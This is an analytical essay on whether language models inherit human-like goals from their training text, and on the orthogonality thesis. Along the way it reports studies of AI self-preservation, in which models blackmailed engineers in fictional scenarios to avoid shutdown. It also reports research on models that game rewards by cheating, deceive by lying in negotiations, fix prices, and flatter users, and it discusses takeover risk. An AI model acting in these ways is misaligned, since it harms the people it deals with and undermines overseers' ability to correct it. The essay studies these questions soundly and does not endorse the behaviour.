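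The comparison with an actress doesn't settle the question either. An actress has a life and plans of her own offstage, and the comparison can lead us to assume that a language model does too. One speaker in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue about this comparison, finds it unconvincing. The misspelling example doesn't depend on that assumption. It shows only that a predictor can reproduce someone's behaviour without sharing its cause, but that is enough to stop us from inferring human goals directly from human-like text.

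### Kind and cruel characters

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a model trained to predict is best understood as a simulator. The definition, quoted in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, rests on the fact that anyone can use such a model to play out a scenario by repeatedly sampling from its predictions. In *Janus' Simulators*, Alexander contrasts this with the systems early AI safety researchers had imagined, such as an agent with a built-in goal. A simulator can produce agents with many different goals. For example, a base model may continue a nurse's diary with compassion and a torturer's diary with cruelty. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) credit versions of this idea to janus, Andreas, and Shanahan and colleagues (2023).

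The experiment with Professor Smith fits this description, because the same parameters produced both the more truthful answers and the conspiracy theorist's. If a few lines of text can switch the model between truthfulness and deception, it is hard to see either as the model's own goal.

Millidge accepts much of this. He writes that language models are "too steerable", because they adapt to whatever context they are given and have no protected memory to keep their identity stable. A model must also understand the hero well to write a convincing villain. In 2023 he thought this steerability made language models impossible to align completely, but also safer, because they could not effectively pursue long-term goals. That reassurance now looks dated, since Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked to maximise the profits of a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers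 and lied in negotiations.

Next-word training does not favour kind characters over cruel ones, so if a model does pick up goals from the text it predicts, it can pick up ambition and spite as easily as generosity. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that a model trained to predict power-seeking agents could end up valuing power for its own sake, even if seeking power never lowered its loss.

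### Where a prediction becomes behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), Byrnes points out that predicting someone's words and saying them are separate operations in a brain, unlike in a language model. A listener who expects a friend to say "no" anticipates the sound of the word. To say it herself, she has to send commands to her mouth, and she needs a reason to do so. People imitate each other selectively, and Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to. For example, someone may take up skateboarding because a person she admires has started, but lose interest if someone she despises takes it up.

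A base model picks each word it writes from the probabilities it learned for predicting the next word, so it has no such gap between expecting and doing. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour. He thinks human-like desires and habits "come along for the ride", because they underlie the behaviour the model reproduces.

This supports the idea that text can pass on something like goals, but it undermines the comparison with the brain. If a language model acquires human-like goals from text, it does so because its predictions serve as its actions, and the predictions of the human language network do not serve as actions. In Byrnes's example, someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns what the man wants and what he gets, but watching does not by itself make the observer want to join him. The same objective could therefore give a language model human-like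 behaviour while giving a brain only knowledge of how other people behave.

Byrnes argues that current models owe most of their competence to imitation. He illustrates this with an example he describes as somewhat made up, in which a model is asked for a difficult mathematical proof and its chance of success rises with each stage of training. Each gain can be measured in bits, where one bit doubles the chance.

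| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Predicting text | 0.1% | 156 |
| Ratings by people or AI systems | 1% | 3.3 |
| Rewards for answers that a program can check | 30% | 4.9 |

With these numbers, predicting text accounts for about 95% of the total gain, but a model's goals need not come from the same stage as its competence. The last two stages add about 8 bits, which is enough to pick out one character from 256. Post-training could therefore add little to a model's abilities and still determine which of its many characters people meet.

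Byrnes worries about these later stages. Raters can't tell a model that is reliably kind from one that would turn on people when it had the chance, because both give the same answers. Rewarding models for solving checkable problems reinforces whatever succeeds, including cheating. He cites users' reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more than their predecessors. These reports are anecdotal, but they are consistent with the earlier experiment in which rewards for cheating made models more deceptive. Cohen and Hutter argue that even very advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument, if right, is reassuring about imitation, but it would not cover a system that further training had pushed away from imitation.

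### How post-training selects a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic accept that a base model can simulate many characters. They propose that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. A conversation with a chatbot is then mostly a conversation with this character, and the character's goals are the ones that matter for predicting what the chatbot will do.

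Part of their evidence is that the Assistant retains human traits that nobody is likely to have trained it to show. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

Evidence from inside the models is harder to dismiss. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' activity that corresponds to the Assistant character. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. If post-training had built the Assistant from nothing, there would be no reason to expect this direction in a model that had only learned to predict text. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* similarly reports patterns of activity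 that control a model's character traits.

A language model can also simulate characters that are not human. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". A machine that sacrifices everything to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The phrase "secret goal" was already in the prompt, so the continuation is not evidence that the model had one. But it does show that human text can supply a goal that hardly any human has.

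It can be difficult to tell which kind of character a model is drawing on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. This behavior resembles both a person trying to survive and the way computers act in films.

If models learn how to behave from text about AI, changing that text should change their behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues tested this by varying how much of the pretraining text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Marks and colleagues report that more descriptions of good behaviour led to a better-behaved assistant after post-training, and more descriptions of bad behaviour led to a worse one. This is good evidence that models acquire dispositions from pretraining data and that some of these survive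 later training. However, the dispositions came from stories and other descriptions of machines, so they were human only in the sense that people usually write such text.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the underlying model might have alien goals and use the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it might resemble an operating system that runs the character but has no goals of its own. They also consider a model trained to keep users talking, which might learn to switch to whichever character a user finds most engaging. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

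Marks and colleagues see some evidence against the view that the Assistant is a mask worn by a model with goals of its own. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as though they were part of a data file, much as a base model might. One could expect a model with stable goals of its own to show some sign of them once it was no longer playing the Assistant. But programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to copy. So goal-directed behaviour can arise without any character from human text, and Marks and colleagues accept that much more reinforcement learning could make their account less useful.

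### Preferences in a coin flip

Marks and colleagues also measured whether a model's preferences affect its predictions. They wrote a user message that offers one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and ended it just before the result. In their example, the heads task is a simple probability problem, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks, and the tails task is a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Excluding other continuations, "heads" made up about 99%.

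They repeated the test with all 25 pairings of five preferred and five dispreferred tasks, presenting each pair twice with heads and tails swapped to cancel out any bias toward writing "heads". A model that wrote "heads" 70% of the time regardless of the tasks would score 70% on one version and 30% on the other, averaging 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well above 50%. Its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

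A fair coin should get even odds, so the base model was the better predictor here. The post-trained model gave higher odds to outcomes the Assistant would like, much as agents in some versions of active inference expect the outcomes they want. The base model was trained on the same pretraining text but did not show this bias, so the preference must have come from post-training, even if the concepts behind it came from the text.

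Claude Sonnet 4.5 might avoid "tails" partly because a harmful program would have to follow. Post-trained models avoid some harmful text even outside a conversation. When Marks and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject. Pairs of harmless tasks, one of them tedious, would be a better test. The 50 messages also shared one format. They are weak evidence of a goal unless the preference holds when the question is reworded, which they don't show.

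Even if a model had a stable preference, researchers would need a comparison to tell whether it was inherited from people. Most people would also rather solve a problem about dice than poison a city, but Anthropic trains its models to refuse to help with poisoning, so the agreement could come from human text or from that training. A more informative experiment would compare models trained on different collections of text, using choices that post-training had neither rewarded nor discouraged. Researchers could score each model's preferences as Brown and Young did for their maze agents, and check the scores against choices described in new words. If the scores changed with the text and came closest to those of the people who wrote it, that would be evidence of inheritance.

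## The orthogonality thesis and the evidence from brains

Looking for inherited goals only makes sense if equally capable models can have different goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that they can and named this idea the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from an imaginary graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist.

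The brain comparisons seem to weaken the case for the orthogonality thesis, because if training makes a model's representations more like ours, its goals might become more like ours too.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he adds that the thesis is about what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent system a goal of their choosing.

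Part of his support comes from Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. If Hume is correct, an opponent would be wrong to say that a sufficiently intelligent system would act rightly just because it had discovered what is right. The system would also need a desire to do what is right, and intelligence does not supply one. Direction of fit describes this contrast between belief and desire.

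Bostrom's argument does not depend entirely on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Bostrom also discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on this, because the man could still be brilliant at planning.

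Stuart Armstrong, whose company later retested the CoinRun agents, defended a slightly narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. His most useful argument for present purposes starts from an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. An engineer could connect the oracle to a less intelligent system that has some goal. That system asks about each action open to it and takes the one with the highest value of

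Σ p(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The oracle supplies the probabilities p, and the other system supplies U, the value it assigns to each outcome. Changing U changes the goal but not the oracle's knowledge, much as changing C did for an active inference agent. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore believe that "Oracles and general purpose planners cannot be built," as Armstrong puts it in a summary quoted in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*.

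Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks designs of this kind would not work because the number of possible actions and consequences grows too fast for any physical computer to evaluate them all. Animals cope because evolution gave them many overlapping values that direct their attention to what matters, and an intelligence without such values would not cope.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, contains a possible answer. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people could work out how to make a lot of them without special difficulty. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical problem. Heylighen could reply that these people would rely on their evolved sense of relevance. They would, but they would be using it to make paperclips, so a sense of relevance developed for one set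 of goals can serve another.

### Possible, easy and likely

People often use the name "orthogonality thesis" for any of these claims:

- Any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible.
- All pairings are equally easy to build.
- A given training process makes all pairings equally likely.

Bostrom's thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal, not that every combination is equally easy to build. In the same paper, he writes that an AI with a simple goal such as making paperclips would be easier to create than one with human values. The reverse may be true for language models, because they learn to write like people before anyone gives them a task.

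Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that an agent with any achievable goal could exist, from a strong form, that such an agent need not be more complicated or less efficient than its goal requires. The strong form describes how a finished agent would work and leaves open how hard it would be to build. Arbital adds that some designs suit only some goals. For example, the theoretical design AIXI-tl can have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, but its designers could not easily give it the goal of creating diamonds. *Orthogonality is expensive* summarises a related argument by Beren Millidge that fully general systems require prohibitive resources, so complete separation of goals from intelligence is one end of a trade-off and not the default.

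Equal likelihood is false for at least some training processes, such as the one that reliably taught CoinRun agents to run right. Yet many people take the thesis to mean something close to equal likelihood. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports an informal poll in which 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis says that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the name misleads people, since "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated".

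### Brain-like words and human values

A 2023 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum, shows how easily people conflate the claims. The discussion was about a paper. *Large Language Models Converge on Brain-Like Word Representations* (Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023) compared how brains and language models arrange the same words.

Each word has a position in a model's activity and another in a reader's or listener's fMRI responses. Li and colleagues tried several ways of mapping one arrangement onto the other. The simplest to picture is a rotation Ω that brings the brain responses A as close as possible to the model's representations B:

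minimise ‖AΩ − B‖, subject to ΩᵀΩ = I

The condition on Ω allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so distances between words stay the same. The two arrangements can line up only if words that are close together in the brain data are also close together in the model.

Li and colleagues fitted the mapping on about 950 examples, then used it to guess words from held-out brain activity. In the best cases, the right word was among the ten nearest candidates about 25% of the time, compared with 0.8% expected by chance for a vocabulary of 1,291 words. Larger models generally did better in all three model families. The first version of the paper described the 25% as half of all concepts. A revised version, *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), corrects this to a quarter and has a more cautious title.

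The paper makes no claim about values. However, one commenter asked readers who believe a future AI might pick its values at random whether the result restricts the choice to values that human language and spatial thinking favour. The argument seems to be that an AI can only want things it can represent, and its representations resemble ours, so its values will resemble ours too.

Another commenter replied that AIs could represent human values "without being motivated to pursue them", and that they might also represent things humans do not. The first point is enough to show that shared representations don't imply shared goals. Suppose a system predicts how much a woman would like each of three presents: 9 out of 10 for a book, 5 for a scarf and 2 for a candle. It chooses the present with the highest value of k × liking. If k is 1, it gives her the book, and if k is −1, it gives her the candle.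 The two versions represent her tastes identically, so their representations would fit anyone's brain equally well, but they have opposite goals.

Shared representations may still exclude some goals. If a system had only human concepts, it could not pursue a goal that no human could understand. But revenge, paperclips and world domination are all human concepts, so such a system could pursue most of the goals that people worry about.

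The first commenter then argued, more convincingly, that even if an AI's representations go beyond ours, its values are not random, or at least not random "under uniform prior", meaning that not all values are equally likely. This is surely right about systems trained on human text.

It is also compatible with Bostrom's thesis, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, of which ten are recognisably human. If all are equally likely, a new system has a 1% chance of getting a human one. If training makes each human goal 1,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance is

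10 × 1,000 / (10 × 1,000 + 990) ≈ 91%

Every one of the 1,000 goals remains possible, so the thesis is true in both cases.

But Li and colleagues' result gives little reason to think that training favours human goals so strongly. Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A model needs good representations of words to predict text, whether it goes on to act kindly, cruelly or without any goal. Suppose that 90% of models with human goals would show brain-like word representations, and 80% of other models would. Someone who began by giving human goals a 50% chance should then raise it only to

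0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

The commenter compared language models with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without human examples and, according to the commenter, converged towards a human style of play. If so, the comparison counts against using similarity as evidence of shared values. AlphaZero would have arrived at human-looking moves because they are good moves, which is no reason to think it also has human desires or fears. Brains and language models could likewise develop similar representations because they face a similar problem.

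The commenter who had separated representation from motivation also thought that overlapping representations probably help in practice. Developers who want a model to be fair may have less work to do if it already represents fairness roughly as people do. The brain evidence may therefore be relevant to how easy some goals are to instil, and slightly to how likely they are, but it has no bearing on which goals are possible.

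### Inheritance from a human template

Bostrom thinks we can sometimes predict what an artificial mind will want, despite the orthogonality thesis. One of his examples is whole brain emulation, in which engineers copy a particular human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The copy might inherit that person's motivations and keep some of them even if later improvements made it superintelligent. He advises caution because the copying or the improvements could corrupt those motivations.

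Training on human text resembles this in one important way, since the system gets its structure from people. We can therefore reasonably expect more human-like behaviour from a language model than from an AI picked blindly from all possible designs. The experiments with stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems support this expectation, because some dispositions from the text survived later training.

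However, an emulation copies the mechanisms that cause a person's behaviour, while text records only some of the results. A full emulation would include the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes locates the source of motivation. A language model has only what people wrote when they were hungry, frightened or in love. An emulation also copies one person, whereas a model's training text comes from a huge number of writers with conflicting goals. Developers may then select one character through post-training, but this may go wrong in the way Bostrom feared improvements to an emulation could.

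Even a perfect neural fit would be weak evidence of inherited goals. Suppose engineers emulated only the language network, and the copy predicted every response in the original. If Byrnes is right, the copy could still process every sentence about thirst without wanting a drink. Evidence of inherited goals would have to come from comparing the system with the parts of the brain that make people want things, or from the system's behavior.

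### Whether intelligent agents would revise their goals

The orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is best known as a premise in an argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021) set out the argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. Its other premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its conclusion is that superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

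Müller and Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will escape human control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach whatever goal one has. They accept both premises when each is read in its own sense, but then the conclusion does not follow. If both premises use the general sense, Müller and Cannon consider the orthogonality thesis implausible, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a more intelligent agent should be able to do so too. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see that as a poor way to spend a life. If both premises use the instrumental sense, it is unclear why the system would be dangerous, since a chess program can be superhuman without representing anything beyond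 the board.

Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom's definition leaves out reflection on goals. But reflection alone would not lead agents to the same goals, because an agent needs some standard for judging its goals. They note that people often reflect when their goals conflict. A person who then drops one goal for the sake of another is still guided by a goal. In an example from Arbital, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to be killed. An agent committed to making paperclips would similarly refuse a pill that would make it kind, because taking it would lead to fewer paperclips.

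That argument assumes an agent with a clear and stable goal, and current language models may not be such agents. A few lines of text or a small dataset can change what they appear to pursue, and their training text contains much moral argument. Reflection might therefore change a language model's behaviour more than a paperclip maker's. Human writing also contains persuasive arguments for terrible things, so experiments are needed to tell whether the change would be for the better.

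Müller and Cannon object mainly to the argument about extinction. If their objection succeeds, it would show that general intelligence tends to include the ability to question goals. This would connect intelligence to values without relying on neural fit, so it would not show that brain-like representations bring human goals.

### Possible agents and trained models

Others accept the thesis but think it matters little for real systems. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls it so weak that it has "almost no practical relevance", and lists reasons why goals and intelligence might be correlated in practice. The simplest is that nearly all developers want AI systems that people can live with and will try to build them.

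In an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel questioned whether developers give a system its abilities and its goals in separate steps. He thinks the two usually develop together, because the same changes during training affect both. They can still be separated, and he suggests that a minus sign in the right place could make the chess computer Deep Blue try to lose, though it would probably be worse at losing than it was at winning. Thinking about trained models this way is more useful than using an abstract graph, because it focuses on what a particular change does.

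Heylighen goes further and says that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values from text along with knowledge. But he also says that these values are only "acquired preferences", without the inner drive that comes from having to stay alive. This weakens his first claim, because if a model's values come only from training, more training should be able to replace them without removing its knowledge. Fine-tuning on insecure code did something like this to GPT-4o, which still wrote coherent answers, though many became hostile.

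Evidence for the thesis from language models also needs careful interpretation. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends the thesis partly on the grounds that models still flatter users and state falsehoods despite having become far more capable. The flattery is relevant because it suggests that greater ability does not automatically bring better priorities, but the falsehoods may only reflect a lack of knowledge. The thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, so it does not depend on either observation.

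No finding about BERT, GPT-2 or any other existing model could refute the orthogonality thesis, however closely the model's representations matched the brain's. To refute it, someone would have to show that some combinations of intelligence and goal cannot exist, and the existence of human-like models does not rule out other kinds. Nor can anyone use the thesis to show that a particular model lacks human goals, because it could be true even if every language model ever trained were kind.
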